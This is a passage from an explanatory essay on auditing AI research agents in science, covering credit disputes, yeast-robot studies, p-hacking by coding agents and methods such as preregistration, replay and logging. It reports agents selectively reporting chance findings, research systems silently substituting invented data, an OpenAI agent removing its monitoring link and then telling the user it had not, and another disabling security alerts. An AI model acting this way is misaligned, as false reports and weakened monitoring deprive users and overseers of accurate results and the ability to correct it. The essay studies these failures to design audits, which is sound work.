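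Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers first reported its repeats in 1987, an observation that proved very important, but it took another 20 years to show experimentally that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the preprint for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

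### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings. It regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre told The New York Times he was worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

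Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin similarly pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

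Anthropic's statement and Mestre's main claim could both be true, because a finding can be absent from the literature and still be familiar to people in the field. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers already knew about these systems, and Amodei acknowledged that a team at Stanford had found one that was similar in some ways. An agent can't detect unpublished knowledge by searching published papers.

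The agents could have reached the same result as Mestre's team in several ways. They could have found the pattern independently, since it is visible in the DNA to anyone who looks in the right place. The scientists who wrote the brief could have steered them towards a promising area. Or the model could have picked up the idea from text it had processed, though Anthropic denies that it came from users' conversations. The agent's remark about seeing the repeats "by eye" doesn't show which of these happened, because a model that had already been exposed to the idea could produce the same sentence.

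Outsiders can't settle the matter from what the two sides have made public. Mestre has the unpublished drafts, and Anthropic has the training data and the records of who could read what. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains that the company may train on consumers' chats if they allow it. This doesn't contradict the statement that it trained Claude on none of them, since a company can have permission to use data without using it. But it means people have to take the company's word about a particular model or get someone independent to inspect the records.

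Researchers could get some evidence by giving the same brief and database to another company's model, one that Mestre's team had never used and whose training ended before the announcement. If that model also picked out the repeats, that would show that an agent can find them without the Copenhagen conversations. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the other model might be worse at biology. A neutral reader could also compare Mestre's dated drafts with Anthropic's full prompt and logs.

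Adam never caused this sort of dispute, because its builders could look up exactly what its database contained. No comparable list exists of the information stored in a language model.

The problem also arises in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a dispute from the same month over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, solutions can break down in finite time. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs of similar breakdowns for two related systems of equations, also checked in Lean. They had worked for about a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

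Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Lean can check every line of the proof, but not where the idea came from. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, has said it will take its time and decide how to assign credit under its own rules.

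## 2025 to 2026: language models join the yeast robots

While companies were building general-purpose research agents, King's group tried two narrower uses of language models. In one study, a language model proposed hypotheses and the laboratory tested them. In the other, logical rules from an inspectable database supplied the hypotheses, and the language model only planned the experiments.

### A language model proposes drug pairs

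In *Genesis*, King's group suggested that the claims a language model makes up could be useful as hypotheses, because experiments can show which are true. *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on breast cancer. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm MCF7 breast cancer cells more together than separately, while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, and the researchers found none of them in the cancer literature.

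They scored each pair across a range of doses:

score = effect of the pair − effect of the stronger drug alone

Five pairs scored above zero. The researchers emphasise the top three, which scored 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, because they beat both positive controls, the chemotherapy drugs doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide. The better control scored 1.02.

That standard was easy to meet. GPT-4 had also chosen the controls, which the researchers concede may have been unwise. Cyclophosphamide had no significant effect by itself, and the other positive control, a pair of breast cancer drugs, scored −2.59. One negative control, a pair of antihistamines, scored −9.25. A pair of drugs with no effect should score about zero, so either the antihistamines protected the cancer cells or the noise in a score can be larger than the best result.

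The researchers retested three of the five positive pairs, and all three stayed positive, which is better evidence than the first screen. They didn't retest the top pair, the antifungal itraconazole with the blood-pressure drug atenolol. They report that eight of the 12 pairs scored higher in cancer cells than in the non-cancerous ones, but one of the eight in their table is a positive control, which leaves seven.

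GPT-4 then received a summary of the results and proposed four more pairs, of which three scored above zero. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from the summary, because if the eight positive pairs had fallen at random among all 16, at least three would have been in the second round about 28% of the time. Asked for a third set, GPT-4 included a pair that had already scored −2.21.

GPT-4's explanations were worse than its suggestions. It proposed the top pair partly because itraconazole would damage cell membranes. But itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking production of a molecule that human cells don't make, as GPT-4 correctly answered when asked. It justified another pair by saying that cimetidine reduces stomach acid, which can't matter to cells in a dish. A pair can therefore score well even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

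The study also didn't compare GPT-4's pairs with random pairs or pairs chosen by experts, so it can't show how much GPT-4 contributed. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that repeats the three-out-of-12 result, notes that comparisons with experts' hypotheses remain limited.

### From 60,000 facts to 1,933 hypotheses

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a yeast system that starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, written in logic. Software searches these facts for rules that describe groups of deletion strains. One rule picks out strains with low resistance to lithium.

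The software found 735 rules and kept 390 that matched distinct sets of strains in an existing dataset, which records amino acid levels inside 4,678 deletion strains. A regression then linked the rules to those levels and weighted each link. For example, strains with low lithium resistance tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine might help yeast withstand lithium. The regression produced 1,933 hypotheses of this kind, covering 16 amino acids.

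Each hypothesis is a large inference from a correlation seen in mutants to a prediction about feeding ordinary yeast. Deleting a gene could lower arginine and separately make the cell more sensitive to lithium, in which case extra arginine wouldn't help.

Brunnsåker and colleagues say they took the hypothesis with the highest weight for each amino acid. But the first seven hypotheses they tested cover only five amino acids, with two each for arginine and glutamate. They may have left out the other 11 because of safety or the supply of chemicals, but the article doesn't explain the selection. Adam's builders published a reason for each gene they left untested, which made cherry-picking easier to rule out.

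### What the language model and the people did

The language model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. One agent received the hypothesis and the laboratory's protocols and constraints, then wrote an explanation and several experimental plans. A second agent picked the best plan. A person checked that plan for safety, and a third agent then turned it into a structured file. Software checked the file against the original hypothesis and constraints. If the file failed, the software had the agent try again, up to three times.

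Robots then filled the plates. Eve, originally built to screen drugs, grew the yeast for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measured the small molecules inside the cells. Other software analysed the results.

People still did several jobs:

- They prepared stock solutions and reference samples.
- They moved some plates by hand, and carried scripts and data between machines that were not on a network.
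- They reviewed every proposed experiment for safety.
- They set the objectives and decided what kinds of hypothesis the system could form.

The last job is a large one. Gower (2026) explains in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* that the team started with the laboratory hardware, worked out which experiments it could run, and then fixed the form of the hypotheses to suit those experiments. Each hypothesis links the level of an amino acid to a trait. One abstract of the preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, fairly describes this as automating "parts of experimental design" within a "user-defined hypothesis space".

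Wik (2026) goes further in the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describing a "closed-loop AI laboratory" that refines its understanding as evidence comes in. The system did use one experiment's data to form and test a new hypothesis, which Adam never did for its orphan enzymes, but a single follow-up experiment is a modest basis for calling it a closed loop. In *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, Brunnsåker (2025) also concedes that the system "does not explicitly update its own models".

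### Nine hypotheses

In each experiment, yeast grew with and without a stressor, such as caffeine, and with and without an added nutrient. The researchers wanted to know whether the nutrient changed the effect of the stressor. Leaving out the terms for the negative control, their statistical model was

ln(growth) = a + b × stressor + c × dose + d × stressor × dose

where the stressor is either 0 or 1 and the dose is the amount of nutrient. The term d, the interaction, measures how far growth with both differs from what their separate effects would predict. A positive d counts as increased resistance.

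The system also chose a negative control for each hypothesis, usually an amino acid with no weight in the regression. The percentages below are interaction effects, but the 38.6% for hypothesis 7 may be the control's general effect on growth. Millimolar (mM) is a unit of concentration.

| | Nutrient and stressor | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Nutrient level inside cells | Negative control |
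|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower, 19.0% per mM | Rose | Alanine: lower, 31.6% at 5 mM |
| 2 | Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower, 4.6% per mM | No clear change | Alanine: higher, 45.5% at 10 mM |
| 3 | Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher, 9.5% per mM | No clear change | Alanine: higher, 486% at 10 mM |
| 4 | Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower, 4.3% per mM | Table and text disagree | Leucine: lower, 36.9% at 10 mM |
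| 5 | Lysine, concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher, 8.9% per mM | Rose | Valine: higher, 22.5% at 10 mM |
| 6 | Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little effect | Rose | Alanine: lower, 15.9% at 5 mM |
| 7 | Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect | Rose | Alanine: lower growth, 38.6% at 20 mM |
| 8 | Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher, 7% per mM | Fell | Proline: no clear effect |
| 9 | Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No clear change | Reused data |

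Three of the nine predictions about resistance were right, three were wrong in direction, and three experiments showed no clear effect. For the six clear effects, the predictions were right half the time, as coin flips would be on average. Six cases are too few to show whether the method has any predictive value.

More surprisingly, the negative control significantly changed growth in all seven of the original experiments, and in at least six it changed how the yeast coped with the stressor. The growth medium contained no amino acids, so perhaps adding almost any of them makes a difference. If so, finding a new interaction between an amino acid and a stressor is fairly easy, and is weak evidence that the software chose its hypotheses well. Testing randomly chosen pairs alongside the selected ones would have helped to measure how easy it is.

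### Three results in more detail

The arginine and caffeine result fits its hypothesis best. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% per mM. Together they cut it by a further 19.0% per mM of arginine. The control's interaction was 31.6% at 5 mM. At that dose the arginine interaction is 1 − 0.81⁵, or about 65%, roughly twice as large. Brunnsåker and colleagues think the cause is probably TORC1, a protein complex that caffeine inhibits and whose activity is tied to arginine, but this experiment didn't test that.

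The original hypothesis was that yeast with *less* arginine resists caffeine better. The experiment tested the reverse, that extra arginine lowers resistance. The experiments on hypotheses 4 and 6 also tested the reverse of their hypotheses. This approach is practical because adding a nutrient is easier than removing one from inside a cell. But a shortage and a surplus don't always have opposite effects, so the result supports the original hypothesis only indirectly.

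The hypothesis was that glutamate would lower resistance to formic acid, but it raised resistance. At 10 mM, the glutamate interaction multiplied growth by about 2.5 (1.095¹⁰). The interaction with alanine, the control, multiplied it by about 5.9, almost cancelling the effect of the acid. The system had chosen alanine because the regression gave it no role here, yet its interaction was by far the largest reported for any of the nine hypotheses.

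The system then ran a regression on data from yeast treated with formic acid to find which small molecules were associated with better growth. It tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked molecule that the laboratory had in stock. The interaction was positive, at 7% per mM, which Brunnsåker and colleagues call a partial rescue.

"Rescue" may be too strong a word. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and a positive interaction means only that the combination was less harmful than the model predicted. If aminoadipate alone cuts growth by more than about 6.5% per mM, adding it to yeast in formic acid still reduces growth, because 0.935 × 1.07 is about 1. A direct comparison of yeast in formic acid with and without aminoadipate would be easier to interpret.

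The researchers also warn of saturation. Suppose each chemical alone leaves 10% of normal growth, so the model predicts 1% with both. If the instrument reads 2% because it can't measure such weak growth accurately, growth will appear to be twice what the model predicted.

### Checking the article against itself

Several parts of the article disagree with one another or with Brunnsåker's thesis:

- Hypothesis 3 predicts lower resistance, and the text reports higher resistance. The summary table has these two signs the other way round.
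- For hypothesis 4, the table has glutamine building up inside the cells, while the text reports no significant increase.
- The text traces the aminoadipate hypothesis to data from hypothesis 3. A note to the table and a figure caption trace it to hypothesis 4. The figure panel that the text and caption both cite shows hypothesis 2.
- The discussion lists hypotheses 2 to 4 as the cases where the nutrient failed to build up. It omits hypothesis 8, which has a minus sign in the table.
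- One passage gives "up to 10" replicates for each condition and another "a minimum of 10".
- The article names alanine as the control for hypothesis 3, but the matching figure in the thesis mostly labels it arginine.

Some of these are easy to resolve. Hypothesis 3 failed whether or not the signs are reversed. It is also almost certainly the source of the aminoadipate hypothesis, since hypotheses 2 and 4 involved spermine and acetic acid rather than formic acid.

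The disagreement about glutamine affects what the experiment shows. If glutamine built up and resistance fell, the result contradicts the hypothesis, but if glutamine didn't build up, the experiment never created the condition the hypothesis is about. The control's label matters too, because that control produced the 486% effect. The researchers have published their data and code, so someone could compare the labels with the plate layouts.

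### What counts as confirming a hypothesis

Each hypothesis predicts that adding the nutrient will raise its level inside the cell, and that the higher level will change resistance. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the aminoadipate result as "confirming the hypothesis", although their table shows that the level fell.

If the first part fails, the experiment can't confirm the second. It can still support the simpler claim that adding aminoadipate changes the effect of formic acid on yeast. That claim may well be true and new, but it leaves out the proposed mechanism.

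For glutamate, the researchers suggest that cells convert the nutrient into something else, which then affects resistance. This is a reasonable idea to test next, but almost any failure of the first part could be explained this way after the fact. Timing might also be responsible, since the team measured levels only at the end of the 20 hours and would have missed a brief rise. It would also have missed a rise that happens only under stress, because its test for build-up compared only yeast without the stressor.

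The formal definitions don't settle the matter, because the article and Gower's thesis define "implies" differently. The system records each hypothesis as one state of the yeast that "implies" another. In the article, this means that an intervention *to achieve* the first state leads to the second, which would not otherwise appear. The aminoadipate hypothesis arguably passes under that definition, because the researchers intervened and resistance rose. In Gower's thesis, it means that if the first state *is observed*, the second follows later. Under that definition, the experiment did not test the aminoadipate hypothesis.

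The article's definition has an optional condition that the negative control should not produce the second state either. With this condition, even the arginine hypothesis fails, because alanine also lowered resistance to caffeine. None of the nine hypotheses has all three results: a rise in the nutrient, the predicted change in resistance, and a control that didn't produce the same change.

### What the logic adds and what it leaves out

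An auditor can examine the hypotheses this closely because the system writes them in a fixed form. The database links each hypothesis to its rule, experimental plan and measurements, and stores every question put to the language model and every answer. The database uses a formal vocabulary, as Adam's record did with LABORS. An auditor can see which part of a hypothesis failed, which would be much harder with only an agent's prose report.

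The database can also make experiments unnecessary. Before testing whether proline lowers resistance to formic acid, the software searched the database for relevant data. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the measurements already existed, and they showed no loss of resistance. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that this hypothesis should have a lower priority. Their conclusion is more cautious than Adam's rule, which would have marked the opposite hypothesis as confirmed.

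As with Adam, the drawback is a narrow range of questions, limited to what the rules can express and the robots can test. Brunnsåker warns that people have to trim the search heavily to keep it manageable, which may exclude important complex patterns. The method also depends on facts about yeast that biologists have collected and organised over decades, so it would probably work less well on a little-studied organism. When the team tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. Newer models might do better, but the team hasn't tested this.

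The constraints apply more to the language model's plans than to its knowledge. The model also suggested mechanisms for the hypotheses, but the team made little use of them. Gower argues that invented facts are not a particular problem when forming hypotheses, because the experiment tests the hypothesis. This is right about the hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't automatically test the explanation that comes with it, as GPT-4's account of itraconazole showed.

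No other group appears to have replicated the yeast interactions or the results for the drug pairs. The yeast study appeared only in mid-2026, so the lack of replication doesn't count against it. The arginine and caffeine interaction would be a good one to replicate first, because the effect is large and a laboratory could check it with ordinary yeast, two common chemicals and a plate reader.

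## Where the comparison with Adam and Eve fails, and what audits can do about it

The checks on Adam and Eve depended on conditions that may not hold for an open-ended research agent. People could list every hypothesis Adam had tested. The hypothesis in its record was the one its software had used to plan the experiment. The software had no goal that a false report could serve, and a laboratory test could in principle settle each claim. Auditors can restore some of these conditions for an agent, but doing so usually has drawbacks.

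### An unknown number of tries

Adam's builders published a result for each of its 20 hypotheses, so a reader can work out how many might have passed by luck. An agent that writes its own analysis code can try dozens of outcomes, subgroups and statistical models and report only one result. A reader who doesn't know how many it tried can't do the same calculation.

The damage also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, using a test that passes 5% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones.

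| | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are true, one test each | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 2% are true, one test each | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% are true, best of ten tests | 20 | 393 | 5% |

In the last row, the agent runs ten independent tests of each hypothesis and reports the best result. A false hypothesis then has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a true one is almost certain to pass. If half the hypotheses were true to begin with, 71% of those that passed would still be true, so starting with hypotheses that are likely to be true gives a lot of protection.

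Adam was probably closer to the first row, because most of the hypotheses it formed by searching for similar genes seem to have been correct. An agent that searches a dataset for anything interesting may be closer to the last row.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often agents find effects that don't exist. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the model.

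If an agent had tested one outcome chosen in advance, it would have found a significant effect about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Testing all 18 combinations of outcome and date would produce at least one significant result by chance about 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna probably also searched through subgroups and model details.

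The prompt put some pressure on the agents by asking for a compelling finding, but it also told them to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The artificial data was not the cause either, since GPT-6-Luna reported significant effects 97% of the time on data from three published economics studies. The researchers had shuffled the treatment in that data or invented one, so that it could have no effect.

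Each analysis was sound on its own. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's code on new data with no effects, it gave a significant result only 4% to 6% of the time, as it should. The fault was in choosing which analysis to report after seeing the results, and nobody can detect that by reading the code for the chosen analysis.

Expert reviewers have the same difficulty. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and picked one to report. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a model to report. Yet when three human experts reviewed each of 40 analyses that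 the agents had picked, without knowing that an AI had produced them, a majority of the three found no major error in 31 of the analyses.

### Committing in advance

The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect the data. Adam's procedure had much the same effect, because its hypotheses and predictions came before the growth measurements. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on studies that use agents as experimental subjects, argues for extending the practice to such studies. It points out that trying one more configuration now takes almost no time or money, which removes a natural limit on searching for a good result.

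Preregistration has two weaknesses when an agent does the research. First, a full plan limits what the agent can explore. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that specifying everything beforehand would prevent the selection, but say it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Second, preregistration protects against selection only if the data don't exist yet, because an agent or user who already has the dataset can run the analysis first and register it afterwards.

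*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this second problem for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of documents. In such a study, a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher registers the prompt and the analysis, then uses the next suitable model that a company releases, so the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to that model.

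They tested this on two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was whether people in a food-diary study ate less on the second of two days, which happened about half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models and looked for configurations that produced a false effect. The effect disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also preregistered their own experiment, and six of seven false effects disappeared with the first eligible model released afterwards.

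These results are encouraging, but the figure for the diaries is hard to interpret. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if it picked the second day at least 53% of the time, and the sample had only 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and would then miss it on the next attempt about 69% of the time. Luck could therefore explain much of the 72.7%. The protocol still worked in those cases, since a lucky result should disappear on repetition, but this is little evidence of how well it blocks deliberate tuning.

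For an open-ended agent, a practical compromise is to let it explore freely on one set of data, then freeze its code and run that code once on data it has never had access to. In simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna's analyses had the correct rate of false positives on new data. When the simulated programme had a real effect on employment, the same kind of analysis detected it in 68% of new datasets, compared with 79% for a test of employment planned in advance. This approach requires new data, which may be expensive to collect or, for a historical event, impossible.

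### Logging and replaying the search

If no new data are available, an auditor can try to measure the search itself. Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it did before. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance if there is no effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the analysis that the agent reported and run it on many random subsamples of the data.
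2. Separate the subsamples in which the result looks at least as significant as the original from those in which it looks weaker.
3. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups.
4. Count how often it picks the same analysis in each group.

If it picks the analysis much more often when the result looks good, the reported p-value overstates the evidence. The corrected value is

corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

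where a₁ is how often the agent picks the analysis again in the favourable subsamples and a₀ is how often it does so in the others. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna did so 10.1% of the time in favourable subsamples and 0.31% in the others. With those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25.

The correction lowered the rate of false positives from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials, and from 97% to 5.9% on the data from published studies. Reaching the 5.1% rate took 640 restarts for each analysis. The corrected test also missed more real effects, and with 240 restarts it detected the employment effect 49.5% of the time.

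The method is least suited to open-ended research. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, the agent never picked its original analysis again, so there was nothing to compare. This would probably happen more often with a vaguer prompt. The correction also assumes that the user doesn't change the prompt after seeing results, because the method can't rerun the user's decisions.

A complete log of attempts is cheaper and helps in a different way. Miao and colleagues pooled the analyses that their agents had tried on the immigration question and removed those with major errors, which left 4,392. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest mostly gave a positive one, so the data supported either answer. The researchers then defined an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run:

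m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, m would be 2 × 66 / 4,392, or about 0.03. The m-value describes how much a result might change with a different analysis, much as a p-value describes how much it might change with different data. Building the whole set of analyses cost about $100.

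The m-value also exposes selective reporting by people. Miao and colleagues applied it to results that human teams had reported on the same question. Of the statistically significant results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses.

An extreme m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong, because an unusual analysis may be better than the common ones. The set is also limited to analyses that the agents thought of. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study of agents working on stock market data, found that the agents never made some of the choices that human researchers proposed.

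A log can also leave out whole runs. If a user runs an agent 20 times and submits only the log of the best run, that log will look complete. Auditors therefore need a count of the runs as well as of the analyses within each one, preferably from whoever operates the computers.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

The design of an agent, unlike Adam's, doesn't guarantee that its stated reasons match its actual choices.

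In one test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search of data on immigration and welfare, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to pick an analysis when its result was significant. Other agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run. This didn't solve the problem, because they had also chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

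The agents in the study by Miao and colleagues gave reasons that sounded sensible. Two of them saw almost the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent assigned anti-immigration views took it as evidence of an effect, while the one assigned pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response is defensible, and someone who read only one would have little reason to suspect that the agent's assigned belief had influenced it.

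Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four hidden flaws in two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They asked the systems to learn a secret rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, a task they invented so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

**Choosing easy tests.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its method on. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly when it saw only the names of the datasets. When the list also gave the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, up from 18%.

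To check whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 peeked at the test answers, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect rule should have scored only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also used a partial or invented dataset in two runs without disclosing it. In one of these runs, the reason recorded in the log was to make training or prototyping faster.

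The researchers found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures of success. However, the systems' choices did depend on irrelevant details, such as which measure the instructions listed first.

**Reporting whatever scored best on the test data.** A researcher should choose among methods before seeing the final test scores, because choosing afterwards rewards luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and reversed only their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training results now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice as before. After the reversal, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the best training results 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the one with the worst training results 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices changed in the same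 direction, but less.

This last experiment is a good model for audits because it doesn't rely on the system's explanation. The researchers changed one thing and checked whether the decision changed. Restarting an agent on subsamples works the same way.

Such tests require access to the same model, which its developer may retire. Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of The AI Scientist-v2's standard models, for this reason. A year after publication, an auditor may be unable to run the original agent. Adam's hypotheses are easier to re-examine because the method that produced them is written down.

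### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor, a 2025 version of Google's Gemini, judged each project first from the finished paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
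| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and checking the paper alone was little better than guessing. Having the logs and code helped a great deal, so the researchers want journals and conferences to require both for AI-generated work.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for an automatic verdict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted projects have a flaw. At these rates, the auditor would detect 78 of them but also flag 270 sound ones, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. The auditor could help people decide which projects to check first, but it would miss about a fifth of the flawed ones.

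Newer models would probably do better. But the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and flaws that arise naturally may leave less obvious signs. They also acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

Reading logs by machine is at least practical on a large scale. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), language models checked the transcripts of about 5,000 analyses. Auditors should treat a record that the agent ran 40 regressions as evidence of what it did, but its comment on why it preferred the last one as only a claim. The same distinction applies to the machine-readable account that King wants to accompany every scientific claim.

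### Reports that may be false

King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest". Measurements may be noisy and theories incomplete, but the physical world doesn't try to mislead the scientist, as a rival in business or war might. That is still true when an agent runs the experiment, but people usually learn the result from the agent, and its report may be false.

OpenAI disclosed a case of false reporting in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent migrating a program removed its connection to a monitoring system, then told the user it had not. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

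The false statement doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone, and the task was programming rather than science. But an auditor can't rely on an agent's account of its own work if that account may be wrong about something this basic, whatever the cause.

The best protection is for someone else to hold the data and repeat the test. Before the agent starts, a custodian could set aside part of the data. The agent would submit its code, and the custodian would run it on that data and publish the result. The agent could still misdescribe what it had done, but it could not change the custodian's result. For a laboratory finding, another group would repeat the experiment with its own materials. Most of Adam's claims about yeast genes still need this kind of replication.

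The agent also must not be able to alter or switch off the log. ABC News describes a second case in which an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team because it had misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages. An agent that can alter the monitoring system might also leave gaps in the record, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

Repeating the work with another copy of the same model is weaker protection than it looks, since copies may agree because they share a habit of choosing the same methods. In the stock market study, 100 agents using Claude Sonnet and 50 using Claude Opus analysed the same trading data to answer six questions. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of methods, while every Opus agent used another. The two models differed significantly on all six questions.

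*When AI Analysts Disagree* suggests that using a mixture of models may produce more varied analyses, but someone still has to decide whether different answers conflict. On one question about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both could be correct if the average share price rose.

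Outside checks also depend on what a company agrees to share. After a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research said that OpenAI had provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood called this an excellent precedent for independent investigations. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed the same incident without payment. Its assessment focused mostly on one week and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Outsiders could learn a lot about what the agents had done, but much less about whether the company's response was adequate.

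### Questions without a decisive test

Adam's builders could purify the protein from YER152C and measure whether it catalyzed the reaction. No comparable assay can show that an AI system is safe, because safety depends on what the system will do in situations nobody has tried yet.

A system can pass a large number of trials and still fail on rare occasions. Suppose it completes 3,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. The true rate of dangerous behaviour could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 incidents in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real use. OpenAI says evaluations can give "a sense of whether a system is safe to deploy", and that they are most useful when they match real tasks in kind and length.

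OpenAI paused internal use of one model after a series of incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models with better results on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is useful evidence that the tests measured something relevant, although it comes from the company that built the models. Tests built from past failures may also miss new kinds of failure.

Unlike yeast, the system may also notice that it is being tested. Gunsilius and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they first restarted agents on subsamples. The agents noticed that the data did not match the sample sizes in the documentation and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers had to rewrite those numbers for every restart. Someone testing for dangerous behaviour would need to be at least as careful, because a system that recognises a test might behave better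 than it otherwise would.

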